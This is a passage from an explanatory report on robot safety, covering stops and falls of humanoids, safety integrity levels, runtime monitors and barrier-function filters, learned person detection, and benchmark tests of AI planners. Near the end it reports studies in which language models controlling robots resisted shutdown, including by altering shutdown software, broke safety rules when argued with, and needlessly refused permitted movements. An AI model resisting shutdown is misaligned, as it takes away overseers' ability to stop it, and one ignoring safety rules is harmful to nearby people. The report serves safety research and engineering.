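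In most of these failures, the robot's feet stayed in place and it didn't fall, but its upper body hit something as it returned to the default pose, because the stopping program had no information about the surroundings. The robot could hit a person leaning in to help in the same way.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise moments when a stop would fail, so that the robot could stop earlier. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network caught 94% of the unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. It did worse on simulated floors with more grip than usual, where a hard stop could make the robot trip over its own feet. Sun and colleagues suggest that a more cautious setting, which caught over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, would meet a recognised industrial grade of reliability. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, later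 wrote that learned predictions of this kind aren't enough by themselves to support a claim like that.

Another option is to cut power to only part of the robot. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, the humanoid maker Agility Robotics describes a robot that recognises a person and powers off "parts of it". Switching off the arms while the legs keep the robot balanced would remove some of the danger, but many humanoids also use their arms to balance, and limp arms can drop what they are carrying.

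### Making the fall less harmful

Other remedies limit the harm when the robot does fall. One is to damp the joints, so that they resist movement and the robot sinks instead of collapsing. An electric motor can do this without a battery, because it resists turning when its windings are connected together. Synapticon, which makes motor drives and safety controllers, sells a version called Safe Active Damping. Its *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes the product but gives no test results. Damping slows the knees and hips as they fold, but it can't do much about a robot that is tipping over the edge of its foot, because the robot is turning around a point where it has no joint.

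Spring-applied brakes or mechanical locks can hold the legs when power or pressure is lost. If the robot is standing squarely on both feet, it stays up unless it is pushed. If it is in mid-step, it falls from its full height like the stiff plank in the calculation, and reaches further than a robot that crumples. Locks are more useful at the end of a powered stop. A robot that has knelt down and then locked its joints can stay there with a dead battery and a crashed computer, as a robot arm can. Even then, the brakes can wear out or slip under a load they were not built for.

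In controlled falling, the robot picks a direction, bends its legs and lands on parts that can take the impact. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* describes an early version of Agility's humanoid as able to slow its fall with its arms. Controlled falling needs power, working sensors, most of a second and an empty patch of floor, so it fails when there are people on every side. An arm extended quickly to break the fall can also hit someone.

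Padding still works when everything else has failed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered the vulnerable parts of a 42-kilogram humanoid with a soft material that stiffens on impact. The robot survived drops from 3 metres and tumbles down long staircases. In a separate test, a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 1 metre onto a force sensor produced a peak force of 86,800 newtons without padding and 11,200 newtons with 12 millimetres of padding. The weight carried about 49 joules, a twelfth of the energy in the 70-kilogram fall. The peak force on a person would be lower, because a body is softer than a force sensor. But the experiments measured how well the padding protected the robot and the floor, so they don't show that a padded robot can land on somebody without injuring them.

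### Wheels, or more distance

A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem. If its wheels are 30 centimetres out from the centre on each side and its centre of mass is 60 centimetres up, the robot has to tilt about 27 degrees before it tips over, and it stays upright when its power is cut and its brakes are on. If it lifts a heavy box that raises the combined centre of mass to 1.2 metres, it can tilt only about half as far. A wheeled robot can also tip over if it brakes too hard or hits a kerb, and it can't climb ordinary stairs. Wheels don't help if the robot balances on only two of them. Four-legged robots come between wide wheeled bases and two-legged robots, because they are usually low and can lie down.

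People can also stay out of the area that the robot might fall into. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is a circle at least 1.7 metres in radius, and larger if its arms are raised or it stumbles before it falls. The circle moves with the robot, and a person may be walking towards it. If the robot moves at 1 metre a second and takes 1.3 seconds to stop, it covers up to 1.3 metres. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed designers usually assume, covers 2.1 metres. Adding 1.7 metres for the fall, the two should be about 5 metres apart when the robot begins to stop. A barrier that the robot can't knock over needs much less space, but then the robot can't work on the same side as people.

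### When the balance controller is what failed

Every remedy that keeps the power on depends on the software that keeps the robot upright. Pressing the stop button on such a robot sends that software a command, which does nothing if the software has crashed. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to analyse their light curtain, safety controller and wireless link, but they had no failure rate for the balance controller, and no standard gave a method for getting one.

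The controller might also fail while still sending commands to the motors. For example, a wrong reading from a tilt sensor could make the legs thrash as the software tries to correct a lean that isn't there. Cutting the power may then be better, even though the robot will fall. So a separate safety device has to distinguish this kind of failure from one in which the commands stop, and a category 0 stop has to remain available despite being dangerous during normal walking.

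A second balance controller, with its own processor and sensors, could take over when the first fails. It might be much simpler than the first, because it would only have to make the robot crouch. It would have about half a second, by the pendulum calculation, to detect the failure and act before the robot needs to take a step, and less if the robot is already walking. It would still depend on the same motors and gearboxes, and a false alarm could make it interrupt a step that was going well.

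Even a perfect controller can't keep a robot upright on a floor that suddenly gives way. Prather and Keller stress that a robot can fall even when none of its parts has failed, because whether it falls also depends on its posture and surroundings. They found no standard test methods for balance as a safety function, though ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that actively balance.

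Taken literally, the second premise fails for a two-legged robot if the safe state is standing up. It is more plausible if the safe state is lying on an empty floor with the power off, because the robot will always end up there eventually. The danger is in the second or so before it lands, when distance is the only protection that works no matter what has failed.

### How Agility changed Digit's stop

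According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, had only one safety function, a remote emergency stop that worked only if the robot received the command.

The company then added an external safety controller, but when communication with Digit failed, the robot fell over. In a conventional machine, it is good practice to treat a lost connection as a command to stop, because stopping is harmless. With Digit, a lost connection was a physical hazard, and radio signals drop in any warehouse full of metal shelves.

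The next version had an onboard safety controller, a control pendant for the customer's staff, and a category 1 stop. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that in this stop the actuators, the motor units that move the joints, keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling. A lost connection now triggers the same stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists these features along with a protocol for sending safety signals between devices.

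This is an improvement because the robot no longer needs a radio link to stop safely. Agility says the on-board controller can step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision, but it doesn't explain what balances Digit during the stop if the bug is in the balancing software. Agility did not consider the new stop enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

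Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them, at what the company calls a cooperatively safe distance from people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit down when someone comes near. Sitting down early is sensible because the robot has time to do it while nothing is wrong. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, similarly argues that robots should slow down or change route before they need a full stop. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that FORT is supplying Digit 5 with a stop pendant and a way to use sensors placed around the building.

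A fall would be more serious, however. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) gives Digit 5's weight as 129 kilograms. If its centre of mass is also about 0.9 metres up, a fall would release about 1,100 joules, nearly twice as much as for the 70-kilogram robot.

### Stairs, loads and people

A robot can stop most easily on a flat, empty floor. On stairs, it has to land a foot on a tread to catch itself, and it may have no room to kneel. A 70-kilogram robot that falls from 3 metres up a flight can release about 2,700 joules, and the danger area includes the whole flight below it and the landing. Keeping people off the stairs while a robot uses them would work in a factory, but it would be hard to enforce in a house with children and only one staircase.

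A load makes balance harder, and the robot may drop it. Suppose the 70-kilogram robot holds a 15-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass. It has to lean back about 7 centimetres to stay balanced. If a stop opens the gripper, the box falls and the robot's centre of mass is 7 centimetres too far back, which may put it behind the heels. Keeping hold of the box avoids this, but the arms then need power or brakes. Putting the box down first is safest if there is time and somewhere to put it.

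When the robot is holding a person, none of the standard stops is clearly right. A category 0 stop while the robot is lifting someone out of bed drops them, and the robot may fall on top of them. Freezing leaves them hanging from the robot's arms, and sitting down could pull them to the floor. The robot is in a safe state only when the person is lying or sitting on something that will hold them. Hospital hoists typically don't drop the patient when the power fails, and they have a manual control for lowering the patient. A humanoid could copy both features, but it would also have to stay upright while somebody lowered the person.

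A stop can also make things worse for someone the robot has already pinned. If its arm is pressing a worker against a shelf when the brakes engage, the brakes will hold it there. Cutting the power without brakes may free the worker or let the robot slump onto them. A 66-kilogram humanoid lying across a person weighs about 650 newtons, more than four times the sustained limit for an adult's chest, so it is unsafe for anyone underneath even when it is switched off and motionless. Backing away would help, but the robot would need power and a controller that can detect which way is clear. Rescuers can usually release an industrial arm's brakes by hand and push the arm aside. With a humanoid, they would also need to know which joints they can release without bringing down the rest of the robot. Lifting Digit 5 would take several people.

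## How reliable the safety functions are and whether they depend on the AI

Speed limits, scanners and controlled stops protect people only if they work when needed. The third premise is that these safety functions are reliable and do not depend on the AI that moves the robot. Engineers can support this premise with numbers for most of the safety functions a factory robot uses, but it is much harder to support for person recognition, which mobile robots increasingly rely on.

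### Sensitivity and reliability

Robot makers often publish videos of an arm that stops as soon as it touches a balloon. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article for the arm maker Universal Robots, Brandt (2023) points out that such a video shows only sensitivity, which is how little force triggers a stop. One successful stop is hardly any evidence of reliability, which is how often the stop works.

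If a robot already stops before it hurts anyone, making it more sensitive adds little protection and can even do harm. Brandt compares an arm that stops at 1 newton of force with an otherwise identical arm that stops at 50. A loose cable can stop the more sensitive arm. Workers who keep losing production to these nuisance stops are tempted to bypass the safety function, which would leave them with no protection.

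### Performance levels

Engineers measure reliability by counting dangerous failures, the faults that leave a safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A stop that triggers for no reason does not count. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety controls of machines, grades each function from performance level (PL) a to PL e. Other standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university text, shows how the two scales correspond. The last column applies the rates to 10,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year:

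| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 400 to 4,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 120 to 400 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 40 to 120 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 4 to 40 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.4 to 4 |

A single robot with a PL d function would have one dangerous failure every 250 to 2,500 years at 4,000 hours a year.

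The level a function needs depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could get out of the way. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, gives the example of a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The light curtain that stops the blade needs PL e because the blade can maim, the operator's hands are near it all day, and nobody can pull a hand away in time. By the same reasoning, the protective stop of a strong robot that spends its days around a toddler would also need PL e.

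Factory robots usually need less reliability. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets default levels that a designer may depart from after a fuller risk assessment. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for the reduced speed used when people are close, and PL c for an emergency stop, which is only a backup.

The performance level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the part that stops the motion. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop as a reference. Its button contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its safety controller with the input and output modules 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two switches that cut the power 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, better than PL e requires. In the team's humanoid cell, the two switches were replaced by the balance controller, which ran on an ordinary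 computer that is not rated for safety. The balance controller has no known failure rate, so the failure rate of the whole function is also unknown.

### Redundancy, self-tests and shared causes

Designers reach the higher levels mainly by duplicating parts. Two sensors feed two processors, and each processor can stop the robot alone. Engineers call each path from sensor to processor a channel. A channel that fails dangerously once in 50 years of running, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, would reach PL c on its own.

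A second channel helps only if the first one's failure is detected. If the fault stays hidden for a year of operation, the other channel has a 2% chance of failing during that year. If the channels check each other many times a second and stop the robot when they disagree, the chance that the other channel fails before the robot stops is almost zero. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such self-tests detect, and in the Siemens example it is at least 99%.

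The remaining weakness is common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. IFA lists contamination, overheating and short circuits as typical causes. For example, a mobile robot's two cameras might both fog up when it rolls into a cold store. Ding and colleagues use a cautious estimate that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels. With that estimate, the pair in the example above would fail at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is PL d, no matter how good the self-tests are. Adding a different kind of sensor might remove the shared cause, but adding a third identical channel would not.

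These calculations cover parts that break at random, but not systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the design, the software or the way people use the machine. If an engineer types a speed limit of 2.5 metres a second instead of 0.25, two perfect channels will enforce the wrong limit on every robot in the fleet. IFA warns that even the most favourable failure probability is useless if the designers have overlooked something fundamental. The standard therefore also requires a disciplined development process, with written specifications, reviews and tests, but it can't express the quality of that process as failures per hour.

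### What the levels mean for a fleet

Ten thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40 million hours. At PL d, a given safety function fails dangerously 4 to 40 times a year across the whole fleet. But a failed protective stop injures someone only if a person needs it before anyone discovers the fault.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady's illustrative robot makes 100 mistakes a day. If one mistake in 10,000 would injure somebody, a fleet of 10,000 such robots with no safety functions would injure about 100 people a day. If every robot had a protective stop at the weaker end of PL d, about 40 robots a year would lose the function. If staff tested the stop every morning, a fault would stay hidden for half a working day on average, and the chance of a harmful mistake in that time would be 1 in 200. The fleet would then injure about one person every five years. If nobody ever tested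 the stop, nearly all of the 40 failures would eventually lead to an injury.

In practice some people would also step out of the way, which Lundteigen counts as a separate factor in the risk. But the calculation makes two assumptions that lower the estimated risk. It assumes that the protective stop covers every harmful mistake, although stopping the robot doesn't help once it has left a pan of boiling water within a child's reach. It also assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail when the AI makes a mistake than at other times.

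Even so, a conventional safety function that is tested every morning prevents far more injuries than even a much better robot model would, as long as the function is independent of the model. If the model made a hundred times fewer mistakes, the fleet would still injure one person a day.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Independence means that a fault in the AI can't block or delay the safety function. If both run in the same control system, ISO 13849 requires the designer to show that they are independent in this way, for example by giving the safety function its own processor, as Lundteigen explains. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) argues for the same principle, with zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical brake for when the AI fails.

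A fixed speed limit is easy to separate from the AI. It is harder to decide from moment to moment which of the AI's commands to let through. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the best-known design for it is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

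- a high-performance controller, here the robot model, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee;
- a safe controller, which does something simple such as braking to a halt;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still bring the robot to a safe state after the robot carries out the AI's next command. The monitor lets the command through if it could; otherwise the safe controller takes over while it still can. A robot that starts in a state the safe controller can recover from, and only moves to other such states, stays safe whatever the AI commands.

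Runtime enforcement with a monitor and a safe controller is attractive because engineers have to verify only those two parts, which can be small. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In principle, a developer could also retrain the robot model every week without repeating the proof.

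The monitor has to interrupt the AI whenever the robot leaves the range of states from which engineers can prove the safe controller will recover. If that range is narrow, the monitor interrupts the AI even when nothing would have gone wrong, which reduces performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) widens the range by recalculating it for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. The researchers tested the design on a mobile robot following a path, with a main controller that had learned by imitating examples. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

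For a two-legged robot, the safe controller also has to include balancing software, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to a safe controller is abrupt. A safety filter is a gentler kind of monitor that changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a method that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) surveys.

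The designer first defines a margin *h*(*x*), which depends on the robot's state *x*, such as its position and speed. The margin is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then lets through only commands that satisfy

*ḣ*(*x*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A robot that starts inside the boundary then never crosses it.

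Suppose a robot rolls straight towards a person who is standing still and must stay at least half a metre away. If the distance between them is *d*, the margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5. Approaching at speed *v* shrinks the margin at the rate *v*, so *ḣ* = −*v*. If α multiplies the margin by 1 per second, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *d* − 0.5,

with distances in metres and speeds in metres a second. The robot may travel at 2 metres a second when it is 2.5 metres away and at half a metre a second when it is 1 metre away, and it may not approach any closer than half a metre. If the robot model asks for a steady 1.5 metres a second, the filter leaves the command alone until the robot is 2 metres away, then lowers the speed continuously. From there the margin halves every 0.7 seconds but never reaches zero.

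The filter has to run while the robot is working. Some developers use the condition only in training, to penalise a robot model for breaking it. *PAC-MAN* (2026), in which a humanoid learned to dodge balls, states that this guides the robot towards safe behaviour but does not enforce it.

The guarantee is a mathematical proof that assumes, among other things, that the model of the robot's motion is accurate. If the robot is on a ramp and rolls 0.1 metres a second faster than the filter commands, it will end up 10 centimetres inside the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that disturbances leave the robot confined to a somewhat larger region than the designer intended. A designer who knows the largest possible disturbance can add a margin to allow for it.

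A person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second is a much larger disturbance. The condition then becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 2.1, so the robot must have stopped by the time the person is 2.1 metres away and must back off if they come closer. If a wall behind the robot stops it from backing off, no command satisfies the condition.

The brakes must also be strong enough. Suppose a designer doubles α to make the robot faster, which permits 2 metres a second at a distance of 1.5 metres. A robot that can slow down by only 1 metre a second every second needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the person at 1 metre a second even though it was obeying the rule when it began to brake. A better margin subtracts the braking distance as well.

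The last assumption is that the robot knows where the person is. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) gets the positions for its barrier functions from a stereo camera whose software tracks people's heads and hands. The camera's depth error is 1% at up to 3 metres, or at most 3 centimetres, which is easy to allow for. But the software ignores any detection with a confidence score below 52. If it ignores a real person, the filter has no distance to work with and will approve full speed towards them, even though its mathematics is correct.

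### Recognising a person

Many industrial safety systems avoid this problem by treating every object they detect as a person. Light curtains and safety-rated laser scanners work this way, and both can have certified failure rates because the physics is simple and they don't need to recognise what they detect.

That rule doesn't suit a robot that picks up boxes from shelves, because something is always within its reach. A typical safety scanner also covers only a single flat plane near the floor, so it can miss someone who leans over from the side. To keep working near boxes but stop for people, the robot has to tell the two apart. The practical way to do that from camera images is with a neural network trained on many examples, which makes the safety function depend on AI again.

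A safety function can use a different AI from the one that controls the robot. For example, a person detector can be a separate network, trained for one task and never updated without a new assessment, whose decisions the robot model can't override. This is better than relying on the robot model. But if both use the same cameras, low sun may hide a worker from both at once. The robot then drives towards the worker and the stop doesn't trigger, both for the same reason. The fleet calculation assumed that these two failures were independent, so it is no longer valid.

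If a robot meets a person ten times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, a stop function rated PL d can miss at most one person in 10 million. A detector that misses one in 10,000 fails a thousand times too often.

Cameras take many images a second, but someone a detector can't recognise in one image, perhaps because they are crouching behind a pallet in dark clothes, will probably look much the same in the next three. The extra images therefore help less than they would if misses were random. A detector that missed 1% of people in each image purely at random would miss someone in four images running only once in 100 million times.

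Detecting a person too late can be as dangerous as not detecting them at all. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) analyses a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light strong enough to injure people. One hazard is that the robot detects a worker only when they are less than 3.6 metres away and turns off the light too late. The analysis rates this hazard as critical and probable, and addresses it with several layers of protection.

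### Why a detector has no ordinary failure rate

A manufacturer can test a batch of power switches until a tenth of them have failed dangerously. In Lundteigen's example this takes 2 million operations, so a switch that operates once a day should fail dangerously about once in 55,000 years. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* describes a 2026 ISO report that combines such figures with the diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that the system detects) and the share of common-cause failures to give a failure rate for the whole safety function.

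A neural network fails on particular images rather than by wearing out, and it fails on them every time, on every robot that runs it. A missed person is therefore a systematic failure, and how often it happens depends on how often such images turn up. A detector that almost never misses anyone in a bright warehouse where everyone wears a yellow vest may do much worse in a dim one where visitors wear grey coats. Because the failure rate depends on the place as well as the detector, nobody can work it out from the components.

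Defenders of learned perception can fairly reply that ordinary software has no failure rate either. The standards accept it based on how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, and they could treat a neural network the same way. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) takes a step in this direction. It notes that mature safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI so well separated that it can't affect one, and suggests ways to manage the risk.

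But a reviewer checks ordinary software against a specification, and nobody can specify what every person looks like in every possible image. The report itself lists the lack of a prior specification and the limits of test coverage among the problems. It is also guidance, not a standard that a product can pass. Its more detailed successor, which includes a volume of worked examples (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*), was still at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

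Developers can still measure how often a detector misses people in a given kind of place. This is weaker evidence than a failure rate calculated from components, because it holds only while the place stays the same and because it takes an enormous number of encounters to show that misses are as rare as PL d requires.

### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

The most prominent attempt to certify learned perception is Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June. It combines a computer for running AI with safety hardware and software. Agility is the first robot maker to adopt it and is building parts of it into the system that detects people around its Digit robot.

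Halos is designed to allow for mistakes by its neural network. NVIDIA describes a version that monitors a warehouse through cameras fixed to the building. The neural network locates people and vehicles in the images. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data, such as a hall where the lights have dimmed. Another program combines the views and discards reports that are out of date or too uncertain. The final decision to stop or slow a robot comes from a simple set of rules running on a part of the chip with its own power supply and clock.

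This is the Simplex idea applied to perception, and much of it is sound engineering. Ceiling cameras can also see a worker behind a shelf whom the robot's own sensors would miss. But the isolated part of the chip, which is built to support SIL 3, guarantees only that the rules run correctly, not that the camera system has detected everyone. The monitor helps when an image looks strange, but not when the network misses someone in a normal-looking image. NVIDIA's launch announcement and technical description give no figure for how often that happens. At launch, the software was available only through early access, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the system's readiness for certification.

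The learned detector's effect on safety depends largely on what it is allowed to do. If it can only add stops to those a conventional scanner already triggers, it can't make the robot less safe than the scanner alone, apart from any effect of nuisance stops. Designers of runtime assurance traditionally go further and bar safety monitors from using learned outputs at all. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict because it makes the monitors perform poorly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, they derive conditions under which a monitor can use learned outputs and keep its guarantee.

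NVIDIA's main example gives the detector more power than that. A driverless forklift inside a lorry trailer keeps stopping because its onboard safety sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, Halos mutes those sensors so the forklift can work at full speed, and it switches them back on when somebody walks in or the images deteriorate. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. While the sensors are muted, though, they can't protect a worker whom the cameras miss.

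That risk may be acceptable in a loading bay that only trained staff can enter and where people seldom walk in behind a working forklift. It would be much harder to justify in a kitchen, where people come and go all day and the person most likely to be overlooked is a small child behind a chair.

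## Whether the AI obeys, and what happens when someone else takes over

A robot can do serious harm without moving fast or pressing hard. A tablet of medicine weighs about a gram, and a few newtons will turn the knob on a stove. If a care robot brings someone the wrong tablets, its speed limit, scanner and protective stop can all work perfectly without preventing the harm. The fourth premise therefore covers harm within the permitted movements, as well as attempts to defeat the safety functions.

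The premise can fail in three ways. The AI may misjudge a situation, for example by mistaking one pill bottle for another. It may not stop when told to or accept correction. Or an outsider may direct the robot, in which case an obedient AI makes things worse.

### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

People can take some decisions away from the AI. A locked medicine cabinet protects the household whatever the model decides, and so does a stove that the robot can't switch on. A separate monitor can also enforce any rule that refers only to things sensors measure, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) contrasts such rules with one against handing over a tool blade-first. To follow that rule, the robot has to work out what the object is, which end is sharp and where the person's hand will go,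 none of which sensors measure directly.

Bajrami and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA tested whether language models that plan a humanoid's actions would follow even simple rules. They reasoned that nobody should trust a model with blades if it ignores a numerical limit. They gave each of four small models five safety rules, then 100 scripted commands with simulated sensor readings and occasional attempts to talk it out of a rule. Across 40 sessions, the Claude and Gemini models broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

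The team also tried shortening the conversation history sent to the models, which makes them cheaper to run. This reduced problems overall, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session. A change to the software around a model can therefore make a robot less safe even if the model stays the same.

Some models made the opposite mistake and refused movements that the rules allowed. The rules let the robot move at up to 30% of its top speed when a person was less than a metre away, but only the Gemini model consistently slowed down instead of refusing. Needless refusals, like nuisance stops, give people a reason to look for a way around the safeguard.

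Newer models contain a great deal of knowledge about household dangers, but they don't reliably apply it when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were only text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to interpret their surroundings correctly, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results don't estimate what would happen in real kitchens, but they show that a model can pass a written test of its values and still be dangerous when it controls a robot.

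*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar gap in 91 simulated household scenes based on safety standards and insurance surveys. Most of the general-purpose models identified the risk when asked about it, but few refused the task when acting. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim, and telling it to look around first might help. In the other half, it mentioned at least one of them and carried on, which is harder to fix.

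Specialised robot models did little harm in these scenes, but only because they could rarely finish a task. They will probably become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless their judgement improves as quickly. The simulator did not model heat or breakage, so the benchmark checked only whether a dangerous arrangement occurred. Human reviewers agreed with that check in 98 of 100 episodes.

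*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a set of 750 test tasks that includes an instruction to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on. It also reports that in another benchmark, many AI agents perceived hazards but didn't make safe plans.

One remedy is to check the AI's plans before the robot carries them out. *LEASH* (2026) adds a safety layer with three gates to almost any robot that runs on a general-purpose model. However, the planner and all three gates share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

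### What Google DeepMind's tests measure

Google DeepMind publishes unusually detailed results for its robot models. Gemini Robotics 2, which it released on 30 July 2026, divides the work between a planner and a movement model. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the scene, talks to people and chooses the next step, and the movement model carries it out. With the release, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests how well a planner supervises the movement model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner has to:

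- refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
- trigger a protective stop or similar intervention when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- hold back tasks that the movement model can't do or that are unlike its training;
- ask for human help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

This list is sensible because it tests what the planner does as well as what it knows. If someone asks for "the blue tablets" and there are two blue bottles, the robot should ask which one.

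DeepMind left the ASIMOV-Agentic scores to a separate technical report, but its launch material charts two narrower tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, collects the figures:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
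| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The planner improved a lot in about four months, but with a score of 97.9%, it still got about one safety instruction in 48 wrong. If a household robot had to apply 20 such instructions a day and failed as often, it would get one wrong every two or three days. Test cases are probably harder than most household requests, so the failure rate in homes could be much lower, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much lower.

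The proximity score is much too low for a safety function. If a robot meets a person ten times an hour, a stop rated PL d can miss the person in at most one in 10 million encounters. The planner was wrong 7% of the time. Even if 99 of every 100 errors were false alarms, the planner would miss people 7,000 times as often as PL d allows.

The planner may also react too late. Utomo notes that its live connection accepts only one image a second. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second can get from 2.6 metres away to 1 metre. Timing also matters for gentle tasks, such as knowing when to stop pouring coffee, an example Hansen and Xu (2026) give in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. In their test of picking out such moments in a video, the planner was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough to overfill a small cup.

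Hansen and Xu also report that the planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. This is a useful extra layer of protection, and Google DeepMind doesn't present it as more than that. The company warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the same feature in an earlier version "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Taken literally, that rules out relying on the model's judgement in a strong robot that works among people.

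These scores also measure only the model, not a robot working in a particular building. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site. For instance, if the planner asks for help when it is unsure, safety depends on whether someone answers and knows which tablets are the right ones.

### Whether the AI accepts a stop

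In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room that contained a big red shutdown button. Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action. The model could see through the dog's camera, and when it saw someone press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the software that carried it out. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

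Three out of ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the real robot's rate may be the same as the simulated one's. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Researchers disagree about the cause. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's team thinks the models are driven to complete their task and have no will to survive. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reports that Google DeepMind researchers instead blamed ambiguous instructions. In their view, the orders to finish the job and to allow shutdown conflict, and it isn't clear which comes first.

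Ambiguous instructions do not fully explain why some models resist shutdown. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested models that controlled no robot. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected the results, but some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules.

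For safety, it matters more that the wording makes such a difference than why it does, because a safety control should work however the instructions are phrased.

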